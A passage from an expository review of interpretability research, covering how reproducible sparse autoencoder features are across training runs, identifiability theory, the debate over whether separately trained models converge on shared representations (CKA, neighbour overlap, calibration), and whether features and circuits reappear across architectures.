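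Larger dictionaries also split features. In earlier work that Leask and colleagues cite, a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, became three features, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Larger dictionaries can also combine features. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can use one feature for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two of the six. A dictionary with room for nine features can use one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity rule favours the nine features, even though they contain no information that the six lack.

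To find such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original feature out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so they don't fully capture many features. Still, the experiment undermines the hope that a large enough dictionary would be a list of basic units. Two laboratories that choose different dictionary sizes will get different features even if both training runs go perfectly.

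### Predicting stability from a single run

Measuring stability by repetition is expensive. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether one run contains enough information to predict which features will return. They trained three TopK SAEs with different seeds on Pythia-70M, each with 8,192 features and 64 active at a time. A feature counted as stable if it had a match in both other runs and as unstable if it had none. For each feature, they calculated six statistics from its own run:

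- how often it fires
- how strongly it fires when active
- how much the reconstruction error grows without it
- the length of its encoder row
- its encoder offset
- its "crowding", the average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary

A simple classifier using all six reached an AUROC of 0.869. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing would score 0.5. The researchers excluded features that reappeared in only one of the other two runs, which makes the task easier than classifying every feature in a dictionary. The prediction did not get worse when they trained five SAEs and counted a feature as stable only if it had a match in all four other runs.

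How often a feature fires is a weak predictor of whether it is stable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, says that frequent and semantically clear features tend to be stable. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stable features fire more often on average, but frequency alone predicted stability with an AUROC of only 0.610, compared with 0.816 for crowding.

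Features in crowded regions reappeared across runs more often than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because every run should have to find a direction that has nothing near it, while a crowded region leaves room for directions to rotate.

They consider two explanations. Crowded regions may hold important concepts that every run represents with many features, while isolated features may arise by chance from the starting weights. Or the matches may be spurious, because in a region full of features, another run is likely to have some direction within the threshold, even if it is a different feature. The twelve-feature circle shows how easily that could happen.

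The team tested the second explanation by checking whether matched features fire on the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second-best. Agreement was higher in the most crowded tenth of the dictionary (0.95) than in the most isolated tenth (0.87), the opposite of what accidental matches would produce. This is good evidence that the stable features are real matches. The test covered only features that had a match, so it doesn't show what the unstable ones are and doesn't conflict with Gerasimov and colleagues' account of instability.

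The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models, almost as well as classifiers trained on those models' own labels. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772, but only after the researchers rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's ranges. Without rescaling, it scored 0.414, worse than guessing. It also did badly when trained on an early stage of SAE training and applied to a late one. All runs used the data in the same order, so nobody yet knows whether the classifier can predict which features would survive a different order.

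### Four ways to make runs agree

If several dictionaries fit equally well, one remedy is to add a rule that favours one of them. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalise large weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda_w\big(\|W_{\text{enc}}\|^2 + \|W_{\text{dec}}\|^2\big)$$

In the language-model experiments, every decoder column has a fixed length of 1, so only the encoder can shrink. A feature survives if its contribution to the reconstruction exceeds the penalty on its encoder weights. On Pythia-70M, the share of live features that recurred across three seeds with matching encoder and decoder rose from under 2% to about 35%.

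The penalty also eliminated about 90% of the dictionary, with the number of live features falling from 16,384 to 1,699 in one comparison. The number of shared features therefore grew far less than their percentage did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Many of the remaining features were also hard to explain. Of 300 sampled features, 115 received no valid description, whereas all 300 sampled without the penalty received one. Steering with the explained features succeeded in 13.0% of trials, compared with 6.3% without the penalty. Counting the unexplained features as failures lowers the 13.0% to 8%.

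Similarity without the penalty was also unusually low. On average, a live feature's similarity to its best match was at most 0.32, compared with about 0.2 for random directions. Lim and colleagues got 0.79 without any penalty on the same model at a similar depth. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly selects a better dictionary size, but they did not compare the penalized SAE with an ordinary one with only 1,700 features.

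A second remedy puts the features in order. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, train the dictionary so that its first feature alone, its first two, its first three and so on all reconstruct the activations as well as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\, \big\|h - \hat{h}_{1:\ell}\big\|^2$$

where $\hat{h}_{1:\ell}$ is the reconstruction from the first $\ell$ features and $p(\ell)$ is the weight given to that cut-off. This removes the freedom to rotate in a case like the three-dimensional example. If the activations vary most along one direction, the first feature has to take that direction, the second has to take the next, and only one set of perpendicular axes remains. The method extends Matryoshka SAEs, which do the same for a handful of dictionary sizes.

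In SAEs with 4,096 features trained on Gemma-2-2B, ordering the features made the early ones more repeatable than in Matryoshka SAEs. The advantage disappeared between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 features, and across the whole dictionary the ordered SAEs agreed with each other less than the Matryoshka SAEs did. The ordered SAEs also take more compute to train, and they reconstructed activations slightly less accurately. Wang and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption about the order can suppress other, equally valid sets of features.

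*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) restricts each feature direction to a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Averaging over all the data would take too much computation, so the method first condenses the data into 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version allows small departures from the averages. On the image model DINOv2, the average similarity between runs was 0.927 for the relaxed version and 0.542 for TopK, with almost the same explained variance (89.3% and 89.5%).

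Part of that gap may come from the set-up. In the published pseudocode, every dictionary starts as a list of cluster centres, so runs that share the centres also share a starting point. The archetypal features are also bunched together. Their stable rank, a measure of how many dimensions a dictionary spreads over, is 5.9, compared with 142 for TopK. Bunched directions are more similar by chance, so the two similarity scores have different chance baselines. Fel and colleagues tested the method only on vision models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text activations and could not get competitive reconstructions.

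Pooling combines several runs without changing the training objective. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and estimated how often each remaining feature reappears across runs. They built a new dictionary from the 16,384 features that reappeared most often by this estimate, then trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens. The new dictionary contained few unstable features and explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. On standard benchmarks, it did slightly better at identifying concepts from single features (0.673 against 0.656) and slightly worse on two tests of targeted edits.

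Pooling needs several full training runs for each layer of each model, and it discards features that only a few runs find, including any that matter in rare situations. The extra training also made some of the chosen features less repeatable again. Gerasimov and colleagues think this suggests that less repeatable directions help with reconstruction and are not just noise.

### Whether repeatable features are truer

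High agreement is easy to produce without any insight into the model. A method that returned the same arbitrary dictionary every time would score 1. Wang and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem when they trained ordered SAEs from the same seed on two different text collections. The average similarity was 0.8, but the later features had barely moved from their shared random starting values.

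Artificial data let researchers measure separately whether SAEs agree with each other and whether they find the true features. Wang and colleagues generated data from 100 known features in 80 dimensions, with some features much more common than others, and trained each type of SAE with ten seeds.

| SAE type | Average similarity between runs | Average similarity to the true features |
|---|---|---|
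| Standard TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Matryoshka, fixed sizes | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka, random sizes | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 |

Ordering made runs agree more and brought the learned features closer to the true ones, by much more than the rise in agreement alone would suggest. Among the other three SAE types, the type whose runs agreed most did not come closest to the true features. The data suited the ordered method because the true features had a clear order from common to rare. In a second artificial test, based on Song and colleagues' design, ordered SAEs were only about as consistent as the best alternatives.

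Fel and colleagues tested in two ways whether features from real vision models were accurate. An image classifier has a known direction for each class, so they first measured how closely the best feature in a dictionary matched each direction. With 32,000 features on the model ConvNeXt, the average match was 0.56 for a relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.17 for TopK. They also made collages of four objects and tested whether a single feature could detect each object. On DINOv2, archetypal SAEs were right about 95% of the time and TopK 81%. This difference is larger than it looks, because always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the number of possible objects. In these tests, the constraint that made features more repeatable also made them more accurate.

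Language models have no such answer key for most concepts, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* leaves open whether there are true features to recover. Testing what a feature does is a partial substitute. Li proposes that studies report both how many matched pairs of features have similar directions and how many have the same effect on a model's output when removed. That would expose features that match only in direction, though two runs could still share a feature that mixes several causes.

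Even where true features exist, the training objective may not reward an SAE for finding them. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the 20 features in the shared plane of their artificial data by clustering what the SAE had failed to reconstruct. But when they put the recovered directions into the dictionary and retrained the encoder, the explained variance did not improve.

When a model represents a concept as a curve, one set of features may be no truer than another. Forcing every run to divide the weekday loop at the same points would standardise the labels without revealing anything more about the model. Two runs that divide the loop differently can still capture the same loop. Bhalla and colleagues recover such shapes by grouping features that tend to fire together or to exclude one another, after adjusting for how often each one fires. Similarity between the features' directions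 was a poor guide to which ones belonged together. The grouping method found known curves for temperature, colour and political bias in Llama 3.1 8B, and an unexpected one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as a workaround, because features that respond to several things at once make the groups less distinct.

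## Whether separately trained networks should converge, in theory and in measurement

A successor model starts from new random weights, so its features can correspond to the old ones only if separate training runs lead to similar activations. Researchers have proved that this must happen in certain ideal cases. Since 2024, they have disagreed about how closely real networks match those cases.

### What a model's predictions determine

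The last step of a language model turns activations into probabilities. Let $f(x)$ be the final-layer activations for a text $x$, and let $g(y)$ be the list of numbers that the model has learned for token $y$. The probability that $y$ comes next is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}$$

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) asked in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* what two networks must have in common if they assign exactly the same probabilities. This is a question of identifiability, which concerns whether the data and the training objective determine a representation uniquely and, if not, which changes to it they leave possible.

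Their proof compares two tokens, $a$ and $b$. In the ratio of their probabilities the denominator cancels, and taking the logarithm leaves $(g(a) - g(b))^\top f(x)$. The two networks agree on every probability, so this number is the same in both:

$$\big(g'(a) - g'(b)\big)^\top f'(x) = \big(g(a) - g(b)\big)^\top f(x)$$

Each pair of tokens gives one such equation. If the model has $n$ final-layer activations, $n$ suitable pairs are enough to solve for $f'(x)$, and the solution has the form

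$$f'(x) = A f(x)$$

with the same invertible matrix $A$ for every text. The proof needs both networks to have the same number of activations. It also needs a "diversity condition": the differences between token vectors must cover all $n$ dimensions. Roeder and colleagues consider this a mild requirement.

The result is encouraging for probes, because if the weights $w$ read a property from the first network, the weights $(A^{-1})^\top w$ read it equally well from the second. But $A$ can stretch as well as rotate, so it can change the angles between features and which texts are nearest neighbours. Suppose three texts have activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The second text is nearest to the first. If $A$ triples the first entry, the second text moves to (3, 0), and the third becomes the nearest.

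Roeder and colleagues tested the prediction on four sizes of GPT-2. They ran about 2,000 sentences through each model and looked for linear maps that maximized the correlation between two models' activations. The correlation was much stronger in the final layers than in three earlier layers. The four models differ in width and in their predictions, so they don't meet the theorem's conditions, but the pattern fits it. The weaker match in earlier layers matters for interpretability because researchers often train SAEs on middle layers, which the theorem doesn't cover.

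*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removed the requirements of equal width and diversity. Its version allows for changes in the activations that have no effect on the output. For example, if a network has three final-layer activations and all differences between its token vectors lie in one plane, moving the activations at right angles to that plane doesn't change any probability. Two networks with identical predictions therefore only have to match, up to a linear map, in the part of their activations that affects the output.

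Some simple properties are preserved despite this freedom, but others are not. In an illustration from Marconato and colleagues, a parallelogram among one network's activations is distorted in an equivalent network. In both networks, however, a flat boundary separates the texts for which the most likely answer to "Is the text written in English?" is "yes" from those for which it is "no". The paper proves that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all networks with the same predictions or in none.

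Real models never make exactly the same predictions, and models that make nearly the same predictions may still have different representations. Suppose one model gives two rare tokens probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion, and another model swaps them. The logarithm of their ratio, on which the proof depends, changes from 6.9 to −6.9. Yet the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how much two sets of predictions differ, is only about 0.000007. In 2025, Beatrix Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small divergence does not guarantee similar representations.

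Even exact agreement on predictions does not determine the matrix $A$, but the training procedure can. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed this in *From Plato to Aristotle* with linear autoencoders, networks that compress and rebuild data using only matrix multiplication. Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size agreed on distances or nearest neighbours within the chosen tolerance. With weight decay, agreement became reliable from 4,096 examples upward. More data alone did not help, because the random starting weights still determined how each run stretched its activations.

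Image classifiers only partly matched this account. After training on 250,000 images without weight decay, all 96 pairs of networks still agreed on nearest neighbours, although Shi, Han and colleagues had predicted they would not reliably agree. Ordinary training can evidently produce more agreement than the theory for the simple case implies.

### Why a shared world might produce shared representations

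Identifiability theorems assume that the networks already make the same predictions. Some researchers have conjectured that quite different networks will become similar because they learn about the same world.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis in 2021. For most physical systems, only a small summary of the system matters to anything far away. For example, the temperature and pressure of a gas affect things outside its container, but the path of each molecule makes almost no difference. Wentworth conjectured that these summaries are the concepts people use, and that many different kinds of learning systems will arrive at the same ones. The hypothesis is about which concepts a system has, so it could be true even if each network stored those concepts in its own way.

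Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, made a claim about the representations themselves. They proposed that networks trained with different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and compared this endpoint to Plato's ideal forms. They gave three arguments:

- **Many tasks.** Each task that a representation must support rules out some candidates, so few representations can serve a very general model.
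- **Capacity.** If a best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it.
- **Simplicity.** Networks tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suppose that this tendency strengthens with size. It would steer large models away from needlessly complicated representations that fit the data equally well.

The capacity argument depends on there being a single best representation. The argument from many tasks does not apply to narrow systems, which may do better with their own shortcuts. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that networks converge partly because developers share hardware, designs and the goal of imitating human performance.

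They also proved convergence for an idealised world. This world consists of separate events, and each picture or sentence corresponds to exactly one event. The learner's task is to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data, the product of the learner's activations for observations $a$ and $b$ equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

$$K(a, b) = \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

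If two events each have a probability of 0.1 and occur together with a probability of 0.05, they coincide five times as often as they would by chance, and $K$ is log 5, or about 1.6. Events coincide equally often whether a learner sees them in photographs or reads about them, so both kinds of learner end up with the same similarities.

Real observations violate the one-to-one assumption. Captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept that such gaps limit convergence, but leave open whether the limit matters in practice. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations of different kinds of data align, but argues that the Platonic explanation is unmotivated. One of its objections is that events in the world are not representations, so representations cannot converge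 on them.

### Two ways to score similarity

Since separately trained models don't share axes, researchers usually compare relations among inputs. They run the same $n$ inputs through both models and check whether the models place the same inputs close together.

Nearest-neighbour overlap considers only which inputs are closest. For each input $i$, let $N_k^A(i)$ and $N_k^B(i)$ be its $k$ nearest neighbours in models A and B. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

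$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i) \big|$$

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of inputs. Let $K_{ij}$ be the product $f(x_i)^\top f(x_j)$ in model A, after subtracting the average activations, and let $L_{ij}$ be the same for model B. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

Both scores have a maximum of 1, and neither changes when a model's activations rotate, but they can disagree completely. This is easy to see in toy models with a single activation, because CKA then equals the squared correlation between the two lists of activations.

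Suppose one model places a cat at 0, a dog at 1, a car at 10, a truck at 11, an apple at 20 and a pear at 21. A second model leaves the animals where they are but swaps the vehicles with the fruit, so the car and truck are at 20 and 21 and the apple and pear are at 10 and 11. Every input keeps its nearest neighbour, so the overlap for $k = 1$ is 1, but CKA is only 0.25.

The opposite can happen too. In the next example, both models put animals far from vehicles, but within each category, model A groups the members by type and model B groups them by colour.

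| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Black cat | 0 | 0 |
| White cat | 1 | 5 |
| Black dog | 5 | 1 |
| White dog | 6 | 6 |
| Black car | 100 | 100 |
| White car | 101 | 105 |
| Black truck | 105 | 101 |
| White truck | 106 | 106 |

No input keeps its nearest neighbour, so the overlap is 0. CKA is 0.997 because the wide gap between animals and vehicles dominates the score.

### The first measurements and the problem of chance

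Huh and colleagues measured agreement mainly by nearest-neighbour overlap with $k = 10$. Their early attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. In a comparison of 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs, models that did well on more of 19 standard tasks also agreed more with one another. Many of the 78 had learned from synthetic images, so part of the agreement among the strong models may come from training on similar photographs.

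Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, giving the image to the vision model and the caption to the language model. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. The researchers left open whether 0.16 means poor alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise.

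Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that a model's size can inflate such scores. Shuffling the captions destroys any real correspondence between the two models, yet CKA stays above zero. According to Shi, Han and colleagues, its expected value after shuffling is

$$\frac{\sqrt{d_A d_B}}{n - 1}$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the effective numbers of dimensions over which each model's activations spread. With 1,024 inputs, 100 effective dimensions in each model give a chance level of about 0.10, and 300 give about 0.29. Wider models can therefore seem more alike than narrow ones for no deeper reason. The chance level of neighbour overlap is $k/(n-1)$ whatever the width.

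Depth adds to the problem because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs many times and recording the highest layer score each time. They set a threshold $\tau$ that about 5% of shuffles exceed, then rescaled the real score $s$:

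$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays 1. Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but found little evidence that they converge on the overall arrangement. They called this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and presented it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

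Shi, Han and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the calibration can remove a trend. For example, if a small model has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one has 0.55 and 0.35, the raw score rises with size but the calibrated score falls from 0.38 to 0.31. In their measurements, the threshold followed the layers with the highest chance level, which are not necessarily the best-matching layers. They tested four families of language models and calculated how closely the ranking by CKA matched the ranking by size, on a scale from −1 (complete reversal) to 1 (perfect agreement).

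| Model family | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. That weakens the case against global convergence but doesn't establish convergence. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, contrary to their prediction. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three model sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend.

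The trend also depends on how the activations are prepared. Huh and colleagues had capped extreme values before scaling each list of activations to the same length. At the middle layer of BLOOMZ, this gave trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, while scaling without the cap gave −1.00 and −0.92. Because the trends change sign with this choice, they are weak evidence for either side.

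### Broad categories, close neighbours and exact distances

With only 1,024 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbours may be barely related to it, because the set contains nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison between images and text with up to 15 million candidates. The overlap for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When they instead counted the nearest 1% of candidates as neighbours, the overlap stayed stable.

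The models' representations therefore match on broad categories but not on details. For a photograph of a car, the closest match in the vision model may be another car in the same pose, while the closest match in the language model is a caption about the same make of car. Longer captions brought the models closer, but the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words. The upward trend that Huh and colleagues had found also weakened for newer language models. Models that scored higher on tests of reasoning and knowledge than those in the original study did not continue it.

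Two language models are much more alike than a language model and a vision model. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models from different families captions of images from the same category, such as one breed of dog. They compared how the models ranked the distances between captions and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Shi, Han and colleagues found similar stability in pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their seeds. As the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 images, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The trend for the Pythia pairs implies that their overlap would fall by only about 4% of its starting value.

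These comparisons are closer to the case of replacing one language model with its successor. Most of the Platonic debate concerns the harder case of comparing images with text, so a low score there is weak evidence about whether features will carry over between language models. However, the high scores between language models come from image captions, so they don't show how similarly the models represent deception, computer code or long chains of reasoning.

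In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) pointed out that neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these two differences, they built a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it connects all the inputs with the smallest possible total length of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links that two models share. After calibration, this score also tended to rise with model size across the 204 pairs. The researchers concluded that relations among inputs converge globally as well as locally.

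Much of what the tree captures is local structure. Shi, Han and colleagues showed that it always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and that these links made up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models. There were usually more of the other shared links than expected by chance, but no trend with size was established.

You and colleagues then required the distances to match as well. They weighted each shared link by

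$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{t}\right)$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are its lengths in the two models, after adjusting for overall scale, and $t$ sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at $t = 1$, 0.39 at $t = 0.1$ and almost 0 at $t = 0.01$. At those three settings, the local score kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and the global score kept 83%, 35% and 6%. A stricter rule is bound to lower the scores. The more informative result is that the rise with model size also flattened, so larger models were not clearly converging on the same distances.

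Shi, Han and colleagues tested whether the mismatch could arise because distances have the same order in both models but are scaled unevenly. They fitted one model's squared distances to the other's. Allowing any increasing curve instead of a straight line explained at most about 0.1% more of the mismatch in a typical pair. The vision and language models therefore also differ in which inputs are farther apart.

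### From similar geometry to matching features

Even a CKA close to 1 would not guarantee that two models have the same features, because the score gives most weight to the directions with the most variation. Suppose two models share one strong feature, and the second also has an unrelated feature with 1% as much variance. Their CKA is $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.01^2}$, or 0.99995. A rare feature for deception could be missing from one model without visibly changing the score.

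A low CKA score does not rule out shared features either. Suppose two models have the same two independent features, but the first feature has 100 times the variance of the second in one model and one hundredth of the second's variance in the other. Their CKA score is then 0.02, although a probe could read both features from either model.

The same geometry can be decomposed into different sets of features, as repeated SAE training shows. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes the Platonic hypothesis as agreement up to some transformation, whereas dictionary-learning methods also assume that each input involves only a few concepts. Evidence that two models share a geometry does not show that this assumption holds.

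Networks that produce the same output can also differ greatly in their internal organisation. In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that each draw one picture. Some had evolved on a website where visitors repeatedly chose the variants they liked, and the researchers trained others by gradient descent to reproduce the same pictures. Changing a single weight in an evolved network often altered the picture in a meaningful way, whereas in a trained network it tended to distort the picture. Kumar and colleagues called the trained networks' organisation a "fractured entangled representation", because parts that belong together are separate and parts that should be independent interfere with one another. Koepke and colleagues cite this work as evidence that matching behaviour does not imply shared structure. The comparison shows that such differences are possible, but it does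 not measure how common they are between large language models that developers train in similar ways.

Matching a feature across models also does not establish what it represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that methods based on statistical association cannot solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. For example, a feature in two models may respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Even if the models agree on every input, that does not show whether the feature represents cats, cars, either one, or a shape they share. The paper recommends studying what a network uses a representation for when it performs a task.

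## Whether features and circuits reappear in separately trained models

Two models can arrange their inputs alike and still use different features, so researchers also compare features and circuits one by one. Saying that a feature reappears in another model can mean three things. The feature may have the same direction, so that a probe or steering vector from the first model works unchanged in the second. It may have the same direction up to a rotation, so that the tool works once researchers find and apply that rotation. Or it may play the same role in behaviour, so that changing it affects both models' output in the same way. In the earlier example of a model whose activations are rotated by 90 degrees, every feature changes direction but keeps its role.

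### Small networks with known algorithms

The strictest comparisons use networks so small that researchers can work out the whole algorithm. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine elements of mathematical groups. In one version, the network receives two ways of shuffling five objects and must identify which of the 120 possible shuffles has the same effect as doing both in turn.

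The networks turn each shuffle $a$ into a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two shuffles. They then give each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The right answer gets the highest score because the product is then the identity matrix. Several sets of matrices have the required property, and mathematicians call each set a representation. The simplest assigns +1 to shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest, which narrows 120 answers to 60. A representation made of 4×4 matrices can single out the answer.

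Chughtai and colleagues tested seven groups and two architectures. Every network used this algorithm, but the representations it learned varied with the seed. Across 50 seeds on the shuffling task, networks most often learned the two representations just described, but some learned others or more than two. The researchers found evidence for weak universality, the claim that networks trained in similar ways share underlying principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. They found evidence against strong universality, which holds that all such networks develop the same features and circuits.

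Networks trained separately on the same task can even learn different algorithms. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer networks on addition modulo 59, which is like adding hours on a 59-hour clock. The networks usually arranged the numbers in circles, but they used the circles in different ways. On an ordinary clock, 10 + 3 = 1. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers: 300° + 90° = 390°, which is the same as 30°, or one o'clock. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies in the direction of 15°, and doubling that angle gives 30° again. Averaging fails for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The networks made up for this by using several circles with different spacings.

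The two algorithms give a candidate answer $c$ different scores:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $w$ sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle. For the correct answer, the Clock score is always 1, while the Pizza score depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in a network whose attention was held constant, but not in a standard transformer. In the first network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, and the Clock formula about 75%. Changes in a network's width or in the strength of its attention could switch it from one algorithm to the other. Anyone who compared only how the networks represented their inputs would have found circles in both and missed the difference.

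McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, later found a similar mismatch in networks with more than one layer. McCann trained five two-layer transformers to track nested brackets. The networks shared their input and output weights and behaved almost identically. In each network, McCann replaced the output of each of ten components with its average, one at a time, and measured how much worse the network became. The results correlated only moderately between networks, at 0.52 to 0.69. These figures are imprecise because, with ten components, a measured correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.9. But they are far below 0.99, the threshold McCann had set in advance for a match.

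These cases show that the same task doesn't always produce the same circuit. We can't infer from them how often large language models differ, because a language model does far more than one kind of arithmetic, and nobody can write down its complete algorithm for comparison.

### Features that respond to the same text

For language models, the usual approach is to train an SAE on each model and check which features fire on the same tokens. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one behind ordered SAEs) used this method to compare Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a Mamba model of similar size. Mamba carries information forward in a running state that each token updates, instead of using attention. Both models had trained on the same text collection and divided text into the same tokens.

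The team trained SAEs with 24,576 features on every layer of both models, then ran 1 million tokens through them. For each Pythia feature $i$, they found the Mamba feature whose activity was most strongly correlated with it:

$$\rho_i = \max_j\ \mathrm{corr}\big(v_i^{\text{Pythia}},\ v_j^{\text{Mamba}}\big)$$

Here $v_i$ lists how strongly feature $i$ fires on each token. Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement for two easier comparisons, which show how much of any mismatch comes from the SAE or from the model's seed.

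| Compared with the Pythia features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Same Pythia model, new SAE seed | 0.81 |
| Pythia model trained from a new seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 therefore appears even when the model stays the same. A new model seed lowers the average by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.02 more. The 0.81 is consistent with the finding that two SAEs on Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features, because that comparison counted only one-to-one pairs with matching directions. Here, several features can have the same best match, and a moderate correlation still adds to the average.

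When the team compared individual neurons instead of SAE features, the correlations were close to zero. This shows that neurons are the wrong unit for comparing the two architectures, but it is a weak baseline for how well SAE features would match by chance. Each Pythia feature's best match comes from about 590,000 Mamba features across 24 layers, so some will match well by chance. Features that fire on a single word could also match because both models received the same word, even if they learned nothing similar about it.

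Simple features matched best. When the correlation was close to 1, both features typically responded to one particular token, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. More than 30% of Pythia features had a match above 0.95. Features for more complex themes mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, often because the two features responded to the same theme, but most strongly to different examples. Most features that scored below about 0.2 had no clear meaning. A high average is therefore weak evidence that features for abstract concepts match, and those concepts matter more for a safety audit.

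Matched features also tended to sit at similar relative depths, which would not happen by chance. For example, a feature in layer 5 of Pythia's 12 layers was most likely to match one around layer 10 of Mamba's 24. The experiment supports the claim that many features in the two models respond to the same text. It doesn't test whether the features' directions are related by a rotation or whether matched features have the same effect on behaviour.

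Wang and colleagues did examine behaviour for one circuit. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, a language model tends to predict "Potter" next. Transformers do this with an induction circuit. One attention head adds information about "Harry" at the position of "Potter". A second head, at the later "Harry", uses this information to find "Potter" and predict it again.

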